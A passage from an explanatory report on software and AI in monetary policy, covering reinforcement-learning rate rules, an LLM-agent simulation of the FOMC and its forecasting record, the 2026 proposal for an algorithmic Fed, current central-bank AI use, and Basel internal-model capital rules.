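Hinterlang and Tänzer also had to assume that the economy's equations stay the same whoever sets the rate, and they acknowledge that the Lucas critique applies. The Fed usually changes its rate in a series of small steps, so lenders who see one rise expect more and raise long-term rates at once. An equation estimated from this history credits the whole effect to the single rise. If a program instead raised the rate by half a point in one quarter and reversed the move in the next, each rise would still have its full effect in the simulation.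 Real lenders would eventually notice the reversals and react less strongly. They might also study the program and try to profit from its next move, as Brunnermeier fears AI traders would. Researchers cannot estimate how strong these reactions would be from data on a human committee.

A partial remedy is to test the rules in models where households and firms look ahead and adjust to the policy. Hinterlang and Tänzer tested their linear rules in eleven such models, and inflation and output were generally steadier than under common policy rules. This is the best evidence for reinforcement learning in monetary policy, because the software had not trained on those models. But the test covered only the linear rules, not the flexible ones that produced the 43 percent figure. A linear rule is a formula with a handful of inputs that a person could read, so the best-supported result of this research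 is close to a Taylor rule with better coefficients.

In models of this kind, people usually already understand how the economy and the policy rule work. That is hard to believe when a program has just been put in charge of interest rates. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025, first circulated in 2021) reverses the setup. The central bank follows a fixed rule, and a household learns by trial and error how much to consume, save and work. The model economy can settle in two states, one with inflation at its target and one with very low inflation and interest rates near zero. In older theories of learning, people can reach only one of these states, and the mix of tax and interest-rate policy determines which. The household that used reinforcement learning could also reach the state those theories ruled out. It learned slowly, and it could drift away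 from a good solution unless the researchers stopped the training in time.

The same interest-rate rule can lead to different outcomes depending on how people learn. Anyone who simulates an economy in which software sets the rate has to choose a theory of learning, and much of the result may depend on that choice.

### A committee of language models

A different approach is to imitate the people who set interest rates. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates a committee of twelve LLM agents, each playing a real member of the FOMC. An LLM agent is a large language model given a role, information and the ability to act. All twelve run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

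Each agent receives a persona, a written description of the member's career, way of speaking, usual concerns and leanings on interest rates. The full system also collects the member's recent speeches, uses a language model to judge whether they favour higher or lower rates, and gives the newest ones the most weight. The agent also receives the committee's previous statement and economic data as they stood before the meeting, which avoids the problem Orphanides had found with revised figures. It must then give its preferred rate, its reasons and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

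The meeting follows the Fed's own procedure:

1. The agent playing the chair names the main problem, such as stubborn inflation alongside a weakening labour market, without giving a preferred rate.
2. The members describe the economy in turn, junior members first. They may not mention a rate yet.
3. After the chair's summary, each member states the rate it now favours.
4. The chair proposes a rate and may change it if too many members object.
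5. The members vote. If most of them dissent, the committee adopts the median of their preferred rates.

The agents can change their positions in response to counterarguments. The program turns each agent's confidence c into a margin of uncertainty of 25 × (1 − c)/c basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The margin is 25 basis points for an agent that is 50 percent confident and about 4 for one that is 85 percent confident, so the more confident agent moves much less. Kazinnik and Sinclair adjusted the threshold for dissent until the simulated members dissented about as often as real ones, so the normal rate of dissent is an input to the simulation and provides no new evidence about the Fed.

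The agents' opening rates follow a simple pattern, though their debates read like policy discussions. For the meeting of April 2026, when the middle of the Fed's target range was 3.625 percent, nine of the twelve agents each began with the same rate in all ten runs. Those with dovish personas, who worry more about jobs, chose 3.38 percent, a quarter point below the current rate. The neutral ones chose 3.62 percent, leaving it unchanged, and the hawkish ones, who worry more about inflation, chose 3.88 percent, a quarter point above it. The persona seems to largely determine the rate an agent chooses, and the written reasons may have little influence on it.

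### How well the simulation predicts the Fed

Kazinnik and Sinclair ran the simulation for all 218 FOMC meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. The simulated rate differed from the Fed's by 8.3 basis points on average and was within a quarter point of it at 94.5 percent of meetings. The simulation correctly identified 39 of 40 rises, 29 of 34 cuts and 130 of 144 holds, or 91 percent of all decisions.

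| Forecast | Average error, all 218 meetings (basis points) | Direction correct, all meetings | Average error, 74 rate changes (basis points) | Direction correct, 74 rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same opinions, no discussion | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| Always "no change" | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

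The Fed leaves the interest rate unchanged at two out of three meetings, so always predicting "no change" is right that often. The simulation's advantage comes from the 74 meetings at which the Fed changed the rate. The Taylor rule predicts the Fed's decisions poorly, but following it could still be good policy.

The simulation starts each meeting from the true rate and the Fed's true previous statement, regardless of what it predicted last time, so errors don't build up. The Fed mostly changes rates in quarter-point steps, so a forecast that starts from the right number is seldom far off, and the previous statement often hints at the next move. In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (2026), a set of slides on an earlier version, Holm-Hadulla, an economist at the European Central Bank (ECB), noted that accuracy was "much lower" without this information.

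The largest errors came when the Fed acted forcefully. In March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by a full point at an emergency meeting, and the simulated committee's cut was about two-thirds of a point smaller. In 2022, when the Fed was raising its rate by three-quarters of a point at a time, the simulated committee raised it by about half a point.

Debate did not improve the forecasts. Kazinnik and Sinclair also fed the agents' first opinions into a mathematical voting model with no debate, and its average error was slightly smaller. Debate did make the agents agree more. Dissent rose by about 40 percent without the opening round on the economy or the chair's framing. In the version in Holm-Hadulla's slides from March 2026, however, debate reduced the average error by 29 percent compared with the voting model. The finding on accuracy reversed within four months, so it depends heavily on details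 of the software.

Futures prices would be a tougher benchmark. Investors trade contracts that pay out according to the federal funds rate, so their prices reflect what the market expects the Fed to do. Kazinnik and Sinclair's comparison over 218 meetings does not include these prices. Without that test, the simulation's record does not show that it can predict anything about the Fed's next decision that investors can't.

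Other simulated committees have had much smaller tests. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used three agents to represent three types of FOMC member and two more to brief them. The best version predicted 15 of 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024. But one of the briefing agents supplies the probabilities of a rise or cut implied by futures prices, so the system may largely be repeating the market's forecast. An earlier system, MiniFed, takes its agents through five stages of discussion, persuasion and voting. According to Hou and colleagues, it correctly predicted the outcomes of 75 percent of the 2018 meetings.

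### Had the model already read the answers?

GPT-4o's training data ran up to October 2023 and included a great deal of news about the Fed. Kazinnik and Sinclair therefore asked it to recall each decision without giving it any economic data, and it got 97 percent right.

They give two reasons to think the simulation does not rely on this memory. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall, including the emergency cut of March 2020. Its average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the cutoff and 9.1 for the 22 after it, a difference well within the range of chance.

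The first of these points is persuasive. The comparison of averages is weaker than it looks, because the later meetings were easier to predict. Over those 22 meetings the Fed cut its rate six times, by 1.75 points in total, so always predicting "no change" would have given an average error of 8.0 basis points, which is lower than the simulation's. Before the cutoff, the same forecast would have been off by about 13 basis points, far more than the simulation's 8.2. The simulation has also done little better than "no change" at predicting the direction of rates since September 2023, getting 18 of 23 meetings right when "no change" would have got 17.

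This doesn't prove that the model was reproducing outcomes from its training data. The simulation gives exact rates, such as 3.58 percent, instead of rounding to the nearest quarter point. That adds about 6 basis points of error on average when the Fed holds, and the later period contains many holds. But the simulation's clear advantage over the simplest forecast comes entirely from meetings covered in GPT-4o's training data. A newer model would make the problem worse, because its training data would cover more of the meetings.

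Forecasts made before a meeting avoid this problem. Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded two in April 2026. Their simulation predicted a rate cut at the April meeting and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. They later corrected the program, and the new version predicts a hold at both meetings, but they already knew the Fed's decisions when they corrected it. They committed to publishing each forecast five to seven days before the meeting, starting in July 2026, alongside the odds on the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Only four meetings fall between then and the end of 2026, so a convincing record will take years.

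### Putting the committee under pressure

Kazinnik and Sinclair mainly want to use the simulation for experiments that nobody can run on the real Fed. An earlier version of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair 2025) simulated the July 2025 meeting, when President Trump was publicly attacking the chair, Jerome Powell, for keeping rates too high. Without political pressure, the agents settled on 4.42 percent and nobody dissented. With pressure, the rate averaged 4.38 percent and at least one member dissented in 88 percent of runs.

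The researchers had built much of this result into the simulation. They lowered the preferred rates of members who were likely to become the next chair, by up to half a point, and made it easier for them to dissent in favour of lower rates. In practice these changes applied to Christopher Waller, whom they gave a 90 percent chance of the job, and the simulated Waller was the one who kept dissenting. They also set the chair's proposal 10 basis points below the committee's median and cut its weight in the final decision from 30 percent to 10 percent, so the chair could move the outcome by only 1 basis point, whatever the agents said. Waller did dissent at the real meeting, but so did Michelle Bowman, who never dissented in the simulation.

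The 2026 version has a better experiment, in which the president demands a rate one percentage point below the current one. When only the chair hears the demand and proposes that rate, the other members vote it down, and the final rate is 3.80 percent instead of 3.81. When all the members hear the demand, the final rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points. A public demand for a rate one point higher raises it by about as much. These public demands change the rate even though they contain no news about the economy.

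Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can stop a chair who has given in to the president but cannot stop public pressure from changing what members want. They cite the early 1970s, when President Nixon pressed the Fed chair Arthur Burns in private and the Fed in public, and policy eased before the 1972 election. Their conclusion may be right about people, but language models may also drift towards a number simply because it appears in their instructions, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the drift would be a weakness if such agents set real interest rates, because they read the news, which would report public pressure on the Fed.

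The choice of personas affected the rate much more than the committee's mandate did. In a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the twelve members with well-known hawks or doves from the Fed's past. By the end of 2026, the hawkish committee's rate was 4.06 percent and the dovish committee's was 2.38 percent, a difference of 168 basis points. In a separate test on 2021 and 2022, telling the agents to care only about inflation changed the rate by about 6 basis points per meeting. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 168-point difference built up over four meetings. Still, whoever wrote the personas for a software committee would have more control over interest rates than the legislature that wrote its mandate.

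Small changes in how the program handles a persona can also shift that persona's position on the committee. The description of Kevin Warsh, whom the administration nominated as chair in January 2026, combines a long record of worrying about inflation with recent arguments for lower rates. The simulated Warsh voted with the doves in an earlier version of the program, but sits in the middle of the committee in the July 2026 version.

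Holm-Hadulla had two further criticisms. First, all members in the simulation read the same material and differ only in their personas, whereas real officials read different newspapers and talk to different contacts, and so start from different beliefs about the economy. Second, the voting model covers only the level of the rate, but real committees also decide what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds. When members vote on a single number, the median member's choice beats any alternative in a straight vote, but there may be no such winner when they have several things to decide. One majority can prefer a cut with no promises to a hold with a promise of later cuts, another can prefer that hold to a hold with no promises, and a third can prefer the plain hold to the cut. The outcome then depends on who sets the agenda, which the model's voting rule cannot capture.

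### Imitating the Fed and improving on it

Reinforcement learning rewards software for low inflation and low unemployment, so the software could in principle find a better policy than any human committee has followed. But it finds the best policy for a simulated economy, and the real economy may react differently. Kazinnik and Sinclair's test scores software on how closely its decisions match the Fed's, so it would lose points for making a better decision than the Fed and would have to repeat all of the Fed's mistakes to get a perfect score.

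The simulated committee may have made a better decision than the Fed in January 2022. With inflation at about 7 percent, it raised its rate by roughly 30 basis points. The Fed held its rate near zero until March and then had to raise it at the fastest pace in decades. The January decision counts as one of the simulation's twelve largest errors, but many economists would now say that the Fed should have moved earlier. Judging whether the simulated decision was better would require estimating how a January rise would have affected prices and jobs, using an economic model with its own assumptions about how people respond.

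A trial at a real central bank would face a similar difficulty. The bank could run a program alongside its committee and publish both rates, but the economy would respond only to the committee's. The bank could still test the program's forecasts, such as its forecast of inflation a year ahead if the committee follows its announced rate path. A good record over many years would be a reason to use the program as an adviser, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if the program set the rate itself and everyone knew it.

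## The 2026 proposal for an algorithmic Federal Reserve, and how central banks use AI today

On November 26, 2026, the *New York Times* published an opinion essay by Sebastian Mallaby titled "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots." Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has written a biography of former Fed chair Alan Greenspan and a history of the AI laboratory DeepMind. He claims that, thanks to advances in AI, "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026), and he calls the system Milton. Charles Fitzgerald, a technology blogger who has wanted a bot to run monetary policy since 2009, welcomed the essay and adopted the name in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (2026).

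Fed chair Kevin Warsh had already built two AI bots before he took office, according to Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed* (2026). He made one from the collected works of Milton Friedman and the other from those of James Tobin, and asked them about current economic questions. Tobin was among Friedman's best-known opponents, so the bots must often have disagreed. Warsh could then make up his own mind, but an algorithmic Fed would have to settle such disagreements itself.

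An "algorithmic" Federal Reserve could have at least two designs. One is a program that minimises a loss function, like the reinforcement learning software that researchers have tested in simulated economies. Another is a language model that follows written instructions, like the simulated FOMC. Either could operate with or without a committee that has the power to override it.

### The case for handing over the rate

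The best argument for trying an algorithmic Federal Reserve is the record of human policymakers. In his August speech at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) counted 65 months of elevated inflation and placed the responsibility squarely with the central bank. Prices had risen by 3.7 percent in twelve months, and he thought the labour market was consistent with full employment. If the output gap was therefore about zero, the Taylor rule gave a rate of 3.7 + 0.85 + 2, or roughly 6.5 percent, while the Fed's target range was 3.5 to 3.75 percent. The rule may be badly wrong for 2026, but it would also have given much higher rates in late 2021, when inflation passed 5 percent and the Fed kept its rate near zero.

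A program that applies a fixed formula gives the same rate whenever it receives the same data, whereas the FOMC's choice depends partly on who its members are that year. People could also test how a program would respond to hypothetical data, which they cannot do with a Fed chair. Warsh told the Jackson Hole audience that he would not say how he would respond if the data came in hot or cold, because economists do not understand the economy well enough for a mechanical answer. Anyone with a copy of Milton could enter 4 percent inflation and 5 percent unemployment and read off the rate, which would help a firm decide whether to borrow for a new factory.

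An algorithmic committee could also act faster than the real FOMC, which may have to wait six weeks for its next scheduled meeting. The crypto news site Blockworks has proposed a simulated FOMC of history's best-known central bankers, including "simVolcker" and "simGreenspan". It would always be in session, debate each new data release, adjust the rate as needed and put every conversation online.

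In *Central Banks in a Bind*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode from October 1, Mallaby asked Adam Posen, the economist who heads the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whether a pause in rate rises just before the midterm elections would look political. Posen thought most people would call it prudent. The Fed had already raised its rate in September despite President Trump's loud opposition. But Posen also thought the Fed was well behind on inflation. Four weeks later, six days before the election, the FOMC did pause. Outsiders cannot tell whether the date influenced any of the ten members who voted for the pause. If a formula set the rate and its inputs did not include the electoral calendar, outsiders could rule that motive out.

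### How much of this would survive in practice

The gain in speed is smaller than it looks, because monthly data are noisy. If prices rise by 0.3 percent in a month instead of 0.2, the annual pace jumps from about 2.4 to 3.7 percent. A program that put each month's pace into the Taylor rule would raise the rate by almost two points, and might have to reverse the move a month later. It could be designed to average several months, but then it would have to wait for data much as the committee does. Axios reports that in July Warsh raised the possibility of meeting less often, six times a year instead of eight, so that every meeting would have two months of new inflation and employment figures. Investors also move market interest rates within minutes of a data release, in anticipation of the Fed's response, so part of the effect arrives before the committee meets.

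Predictability also has a drawback. Warsh described a "hall-of-mirrors problem", in which markets rely on the Fed's guidance while the Fed relies on market prices, and both can miss what is happening in the economy. Suppose Milton's code is public and one of its inputs is the yield on government bonds. Traders come to expect a rate cut and buy bonds, which lowers yields. Milton treats lower yields as a sign of a weakening economy and cuts the rate, so the traders' prediction comes true even though the economy hasn't changed. Removing market prices from the inputs would prevent this, but they are some of the most up-to-date information a central bank has, and Warsh wants the Fed to follow them more closely.

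Freedom from political pressure would depend on who could change the program. The Supreme Court's June ruling left Fed governors protected against dismissal over their views on interest rates, but no law protects software from being replaced by a version that sets lower rates, and officials could describe the change as routine maintenance. Blockworks sees an advantage in letting presidents appoint simulated central bankers "knowing exactly what they'd get". Real appointees sometimes surprise the president who chose them, which helps keep the Fed independent. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulations also suggest that the rate a language model chooses can drift towards one that a president publicly demands, so a Milton built on a language model would also need to be shielded from the news.

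### Choosing the weight on unemployment

Milton's goals present a harder problem. "Price stability" and "maximum employment" fit in a headline, but a program that minimises a loss needs numbers. A simple version is

loss = (inflation − 2)² + λ(unemployment − 4.5)²

It assumes full employment means 4.5 percent unemployment. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much unemployment counts relative to inflation.

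Suppose the program can bring about one of two outcomes:

| Outcome | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 4.5% | 1 |
| B | 2% | 6% | 2.25λ |

A is better when 2.25λ is greater than 1, which happens when λ is above about 0.44, and B is better below that. At 0.5, the weight that Wang and colleagues used, B's loss is 1.125, so the program chooses A. Lowering the weight to 0.4 reduces B's loss to 0.9, and the program chooses B. In the United States, the extra 1.5 percentage points of unemployment in B would put roughly two and a half million people out of work.

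Past data can help estimate how much unemployment it takes to lower inflation by a percentage point, but they can't determine how much is worth accepting, because that depends on how people value jobs and stable prices, and on whose losses count for more.

The program's choice also depends on its unemployment target of 4.5 percent. In August, Warsh regarded 4.1 percent unemployment as consistent with full employment. If the designers use that figure instead, the two outcomes tie when λ is about 0.29, rather than 0.44. With λ at 0.35, lowering the target from 4.5 to 4.1 percent would therefore change the program's choice from B to A. The resolution of a dispute among statisticians over 0.4 percentage points would determine the choice without anyone having discussed the trade-off.

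Even if the conflict between the two goals is temporary, a program has to choose how fast to bring inflation down. Warsh said that he does not think the goals work at cross-purposes over the medium term, and that high inflation itself damages prosperity. On a fast route, inflation might be 3 percent and unemployment 6 percent in the first year, with both on target in the second. On a slow route, inflation might be 3.5 percent and then 2.5 percent, with unemployment at 5 percent in both years. The total losses are 1 + 2.25λ for the fast route and 2.5 + 0.5λ for the slow one, so the fast route has the lower loss only if λ is below about 0.86. Warsh's standard is that inflation must be moving to the target "clearly and at sufficient speed". A program needs a number for "sufficient", whereas committee members can agree on the wording and mean different things by it.

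A language model could accept the sentence as written, but its training and instructions would still lead it to prefer some outcomes to others, so the weight would only be hidden. An auditor could estimate λ by asking the model to choose between A and B, then repeating the question with 5.5 percent unemployment in B, which moves the value of λ at which the two options tie from 0.44 to 1. A model that picks A the first time and B the second behaves as if λ lay between those values. If rewording the question changed its answer, the model would have no stable weight.

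Making λ explicit could improve on current practice. FOMC members never publish a weight, so voters do not know how much unemployment each of them would accept. But someone would have to choose the number, and Congress has the best claim to do so. However, Congress has left the balance between the two goals open since the 1970s, and a majority could raise λ before an election. If the FOMC chose λ, it would give up the more technical part of its job but keep the most political part. If no public authority chose it, the engineers would have to.

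### When something new happens

The AI boom is a good test, since no earlier period looks much like it. Building data centres raises demand for chips, power and construction workers, which pushes prices up. If AI later makes firms more productive, the economy can produce more and prices should come down. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel organisation that serves central banks, warn in a paper reported by Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* that AI affects demand and supply at the same time and differently across sectors. It may also shift the natural rates of interest and unemployment, which nobody can observe. A central bank that overestimates the gains in supply will leave rates too low, and one that underestimates them could cause a recession.

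Fed officials disagree about how the AI boom affects inflation. Warsh used to stress that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which might allow lower rates. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) notes that many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price rises. Milton could not settle this disagreement using decades of past data.

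Advocates can answer that people have no data on unprecedented events either, and that an AI could receive new instructions. This argument is stronger for language models than for formulas such as the Taylor rule, which cannot respond to a pandemic until output falls. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee did cut its rate in March 2020, though by less than the Fed.

But whoever writes the instruction can largely set the rate. Suppose Milton follows something like the Taylor rule and an official tells it to assume that AI has raised potential output by 2 percent. The output gap falls by two percentage points and the rate falls by one, as much as four ordinary quarter-point cuts. The instruction looks like a technical correction, and the official never has to vote for a lower rate.

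A power to give such instructions also brings back the problem Kydland and Prescott identified. Policymakers can nearly always find a reason to treat the current year as special, and workers and firms who expect exceptions will not believe the rule. Without that power, the program would keep applying its old assumptions to a changed economy, much as TerraUSD's program kept creating Luna. A law could limit both problems by requiring, for example, a two-thirds vote of the FOMC for any instruction, immediate publication, and an expiry date six months later. The FOMC would then still meet to decide whether the program's usual answer is wrong, and in a turbulent decade it might meet often.

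### What central banks do with AI now

No central bank has given a program this kind of authority. In autumn 2024, the BIS's statistics committee ran a survey covering 60 jurisdictions (Naudon 2026, *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML*). According to the BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, 33 percent of the central banks were discussing AI extensively for their own use, 62 percent moderately and 5 percent not at all. Discussion is a low bar, though the banks were also experimenting with language models for finding information, writing code and analysing data. The BIS described many of them as still in the "initial adoption phase". The survey is two years old, and AI models have improved a lot since. Even so, Cova (2026), in the October 2026 BIS report *AI readiness in central banks*, still attributes central banks' interest in AI to its potential to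 support their activities.

A smaller survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, covered ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion. The banks that had made the most progress in using AI were the most cautious about its risks, NDTV reported, and one participant said that "decisions must remain with people". Ten banks are too few to represent the rest, but the pattern suggests that central bankers' caution doesn't come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

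Since late 2022, for example, staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) have used a machine-learning model to forecast inflation in the euro area. The model, a quantile regression forest, uses dozens of economic series, including costs, economic activity, expectations and financial conditions. *Density Forecasts of Inflation* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2023) describes the method.

The forest consists of many decision trees. A tree sorts past months by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether energy prices rose more than 10 percent over the year, or whether firms expected to raise their own prices. The software picks the questions that best separate months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation. To make a forecast, it runs the current month through the same questions and uses the past months in the same group. One tree is unreliable, so the software combines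 hundreds, each grown from a different random part of the data.

Suppose a group contains five past months, and inflation a year after each was 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.0 percent. An ordinary forest would give the average, 2.8 percent. A quantile forest keeps all five values, so staff can see a median forecast of 2.4 percent and some risk of 5 percent. This helps officials who care about bad outcomes as well as likely ones. The method can also pick up effects that a straight-line equation misses, such as when firms absorb small rises in energy costs but pass on large ones.

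Lenza and colleagues found the forest competitive with the best linear models and with surveys of professional forecasters, though not much more accurate. Its middle forecasts also moved closely with the ECB's official ones, which include the judgement of its staff. The researchers take this as a sign that the staff were already allowing for mild non-linear effects that most of the ECB's equations leave out.

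The method bases its forecasts on past inflation rates, so it cannot predict a rate higher than any in its data. Before 2021, inflation in the euro area had never gone much above 4 percent, but in October 2022 it exceeded 10 percent. A forest trained only on the earlier years could not have forecast a rate that high, whatever its inputs showed.

This model is advisory and plays only an indirect part in the rate decision. Staff use it alongside other models to prepare and check their projections for the Governing Council, whose members set the rate and explain it to the public. If the model is wrong, economists can compare it with the others and trace which inputs drove the forecast. Nobody needs a special procedure to override it, because its forecasts do not set the rate.

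### Warsh's plans for the Fed

Warsh is more enthusiastic about AI than most central bankers, but his official statements stop well short of Mallaby's proposal. He said at Jackson Hole that he wished a simple function like a Taylor rule "could be rigorously relied upon", but that economic knowledge does not extend that far, "at least not yet". He promised to work on more reliable models and more robust rules to guide decisions, but called accuracy in forecasting "still just an aspiration".

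By October he sounded more confident. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is* (2026) relays a journalist's post in which Warsh predicts that AI will "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts. He said the Fed currently tortures its data with old-fashioned models to find the trend in inflation, but soon will not have to. Both remarks concern the information that reaches the committee, and he did not suggest in either that software should vote or replace the committee.

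Warsh's task force on productivity and jobs studies how AI affects the economy, and is not a step towards an algorithmic Fed. Its questions are whether productivity will rise and for how long, whether AI will complement workers or replace them, and who will earn the profits. It is one of five task forces that Warsh announced in June. The others cover communication, the Fed's balance sheet, its approach to inflation, and its sources of data, according to Haver Analytics' *Fed Warsh* (2026). The task forces' recommendations are due by the end of the year, and Warsh said that they would have no bearing on current decisions. At the productivity task force's conference in San Francisco on November 16, he talked about faster innovation, job losses and a possible fall in share prices.

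Warsh's changes inside the Fed have more to do with delegation. Axios reports that dozens of employees are testing AI in a closed environment to see whether it can produce better data and analysis. Warsh hopes the Fed will eventually track inflation and growth using live data from retailers, banks and other companies instead of government surveys, which arrive late and are later revised. This might ease the problem that Orphanides found in the data of the 1970s, though live sales figures would not reveal potential output. It would also make the Fed depend on companies that have a stake in its decisions, and on software that turns billions of transactions into one number that no official could check by hand.

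For the time being, the Fed sets rates as it did before, with government statistics and a vote.

### When advice becomes the decision

A central bank could give a program most of the control over interest rates without deciding to, simply by coming to rely on its forecasts. Suppose the members of a committee roughly follow the Taylor rule but apply it to forecast inflation. If the program raises its inflation forecast from 2 to 3 percent, the interest rate they favour goes up by 1.5 percentage points. They still debate and vote, and may believe that they are exercising judgement, but the forecast has largely determined the rate they choose.

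The obvious defence is to have software predict what each policy would do and let officials decide which result they want. Officials would keep control of λ and delegate the rest. This is sensible, and probably the best arrangement available, but forecasts are not purely factual. Any forecast of inflation in 2028 assumes something about how much AI will raise productivity, so a committee that accepts the forecast also accepts an assumption on which reasonable economists disagree.

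Human advisers have this kind of influence too. Fed staff have long prepared the forecasts that open the committee's discussion. But a governor can ask the economist who wrote a forecast why it has changed, call somebody else who disagrees, and learn over the years whose judgement to trust. Policymakers at the ECB can question its model in a similar way, because staff keep other models to compare it with. The risk grows when one system is clearly more accurate than the alternatives, because the bank then has less reason to pay for them.

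A central bank can test whether its staff still add anything to the program's forecasts by having some of them write their own before they see the program's, and keeping a record of both. Writing forecasts would also keep staff in practice at forming their own view, which they will need when the program goes wrong. Counting how often officials reject the program's advice would be less informative, because a count of zero could mean either that the program is excellent or that officials have stopped checking.

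The economists who do that work may not be there. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said in October that if he returned to the job he would rely on AI rather than staff economists for much of the day-to-day analysis. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected the reactions. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, noted that Furman's junior staff had gone on to run Treasury economic policy and a Fed institute, which no AI model does. Anna Wong of Bloomberg welcomed the power AI gives a senior person with an idea, but worried that if nobody trains successors to today's ageing experts, the ideas will eventually come from AI too.

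Casey Mulligan, now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, had the opposite experience. He built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists, because faster and better research increased demand for it. That may hold for offices with a long queue of unanswered questions. A rate-setting committee answers one main question eight times a year, and a program that answers it well could leave little demand for a second opinion.

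## Bank capital rules that rely on the banks' own models

Central banks use software to advise the people who set interest rates. Bank regulators went further decades ago and let statistical models determine how much capital a large bank must hold. The banks build these internal models themselves. A supervisor must approve each model and can later demand changes, but an approved model's results take effect without an official deciding each case.

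The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards through agreements that its member countries write into their own law. The first agreement, Basel I (1988), sorted bank assets into a few broad groups and gave each group a risk weight. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its risk weight and needed capital worth 8 percent of the total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent, so a $100 loan required $8 of capital.

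The same capital requirement applied to every company, sound or shaky, so a bank could lend to a shaky one, charge more interest and hold no more capital. Basel II (2004) tried to remove this incentive to make riskier loans by letting banks estimate the risk of each borrower, in the internal ratings-based approach.

### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The two most important estimates are the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the debt the bank would then lose. In the simpler version of the approach, banks estimate only the PD and regulators supply the rest. In the advanced version, banks estimate both, along with how much the borrower will owe at default.

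With a PD of 1 percent and an LGD of 45 percent, a bank loses 0.45 percent of its loans in an average year. It should cover this from the interest it charges. Capital is for years that are much worse than average, and the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula. In words, it is

capital = LGD × (default rate in a terrible year − default rate in an average year)

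A terrible year is one so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. In symbols, and leaving out an adjustment for the length of the loan, the formula is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, and G does the reverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move with the economy. The higher it is, the more of them default together. For large companies it is very nearly

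R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

The rules set R higher for safe companies, on the reasoning that they usually fail only when the whole economy is in trouble, whereas weaker firms often fail because of their own problems.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in a terrible year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| The same, minus the PD | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Capital, at an LGD of 45% | 5.9% of the loan | 4.2% of the loan |

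The adjustment for length raises these figures to about 7.4 and 5.6 percent for a loan of two and a half years.

If a bank halves its estimate of borrowers' probability of default (PD) from 1 to 0.5 percent, it can make 40 percent more loans with the same capital, even though the borrowers are no safer than before. Its shareholders keep the extra profit in good years, while depositors, deposit insurers or taxpayers may bear part of the loss in a very bad one. The bank's incentive to lower its estimates is strongest for borrowers who already look safe. Lowering a PD from 1 to 0.5 percent reduces required capital by 1.7 percent of the loan, while lowering it from 5 to 4.5 percent reduces required capital by only about 0.4 percent of the loan.

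The Basel Committee chose the one-in-a-thousand standard partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. But if the true probability of default is 1 percent and the bank reports 0.5 percent, the same formula implies that losses will exceed the bank's capital about once in 250 years instead of once in a thousand.

The formula also assumes that the bank's loans are well spread out. A bank that lends only to property developers in one city needs no more capital under the formula than one that lends across the whole economy, so supervisors have to deal with such concentrations separately.

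### How German banks used their discretion

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether banks gave in to this temptation. It studies German corporate loans from 2008 to 2012, using a central bank register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied to use internal models, but these were the largest banks and made about half of the loans.

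The 45 banks switched to the new rules one portfolio at a time, because a supervisor had to approve the models for each. Until its models were approved, a portfolio stayed under the standard approach, which set the risk weight for corporate loans at 100 percent, much as Basel I had. Banks still had to report a PD, the estimated chance of default within a year, for every borrower in such a portfolio, but it did not affect their capital. A company could therefore borrow from two banks that both estimated its PD, with the estimate affecting capital at only one of them.

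For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. This comparison cannot show which lender was right, so Behn and colleagues also looked at how many borrowers went on to default:

| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Under internal models | Under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
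| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

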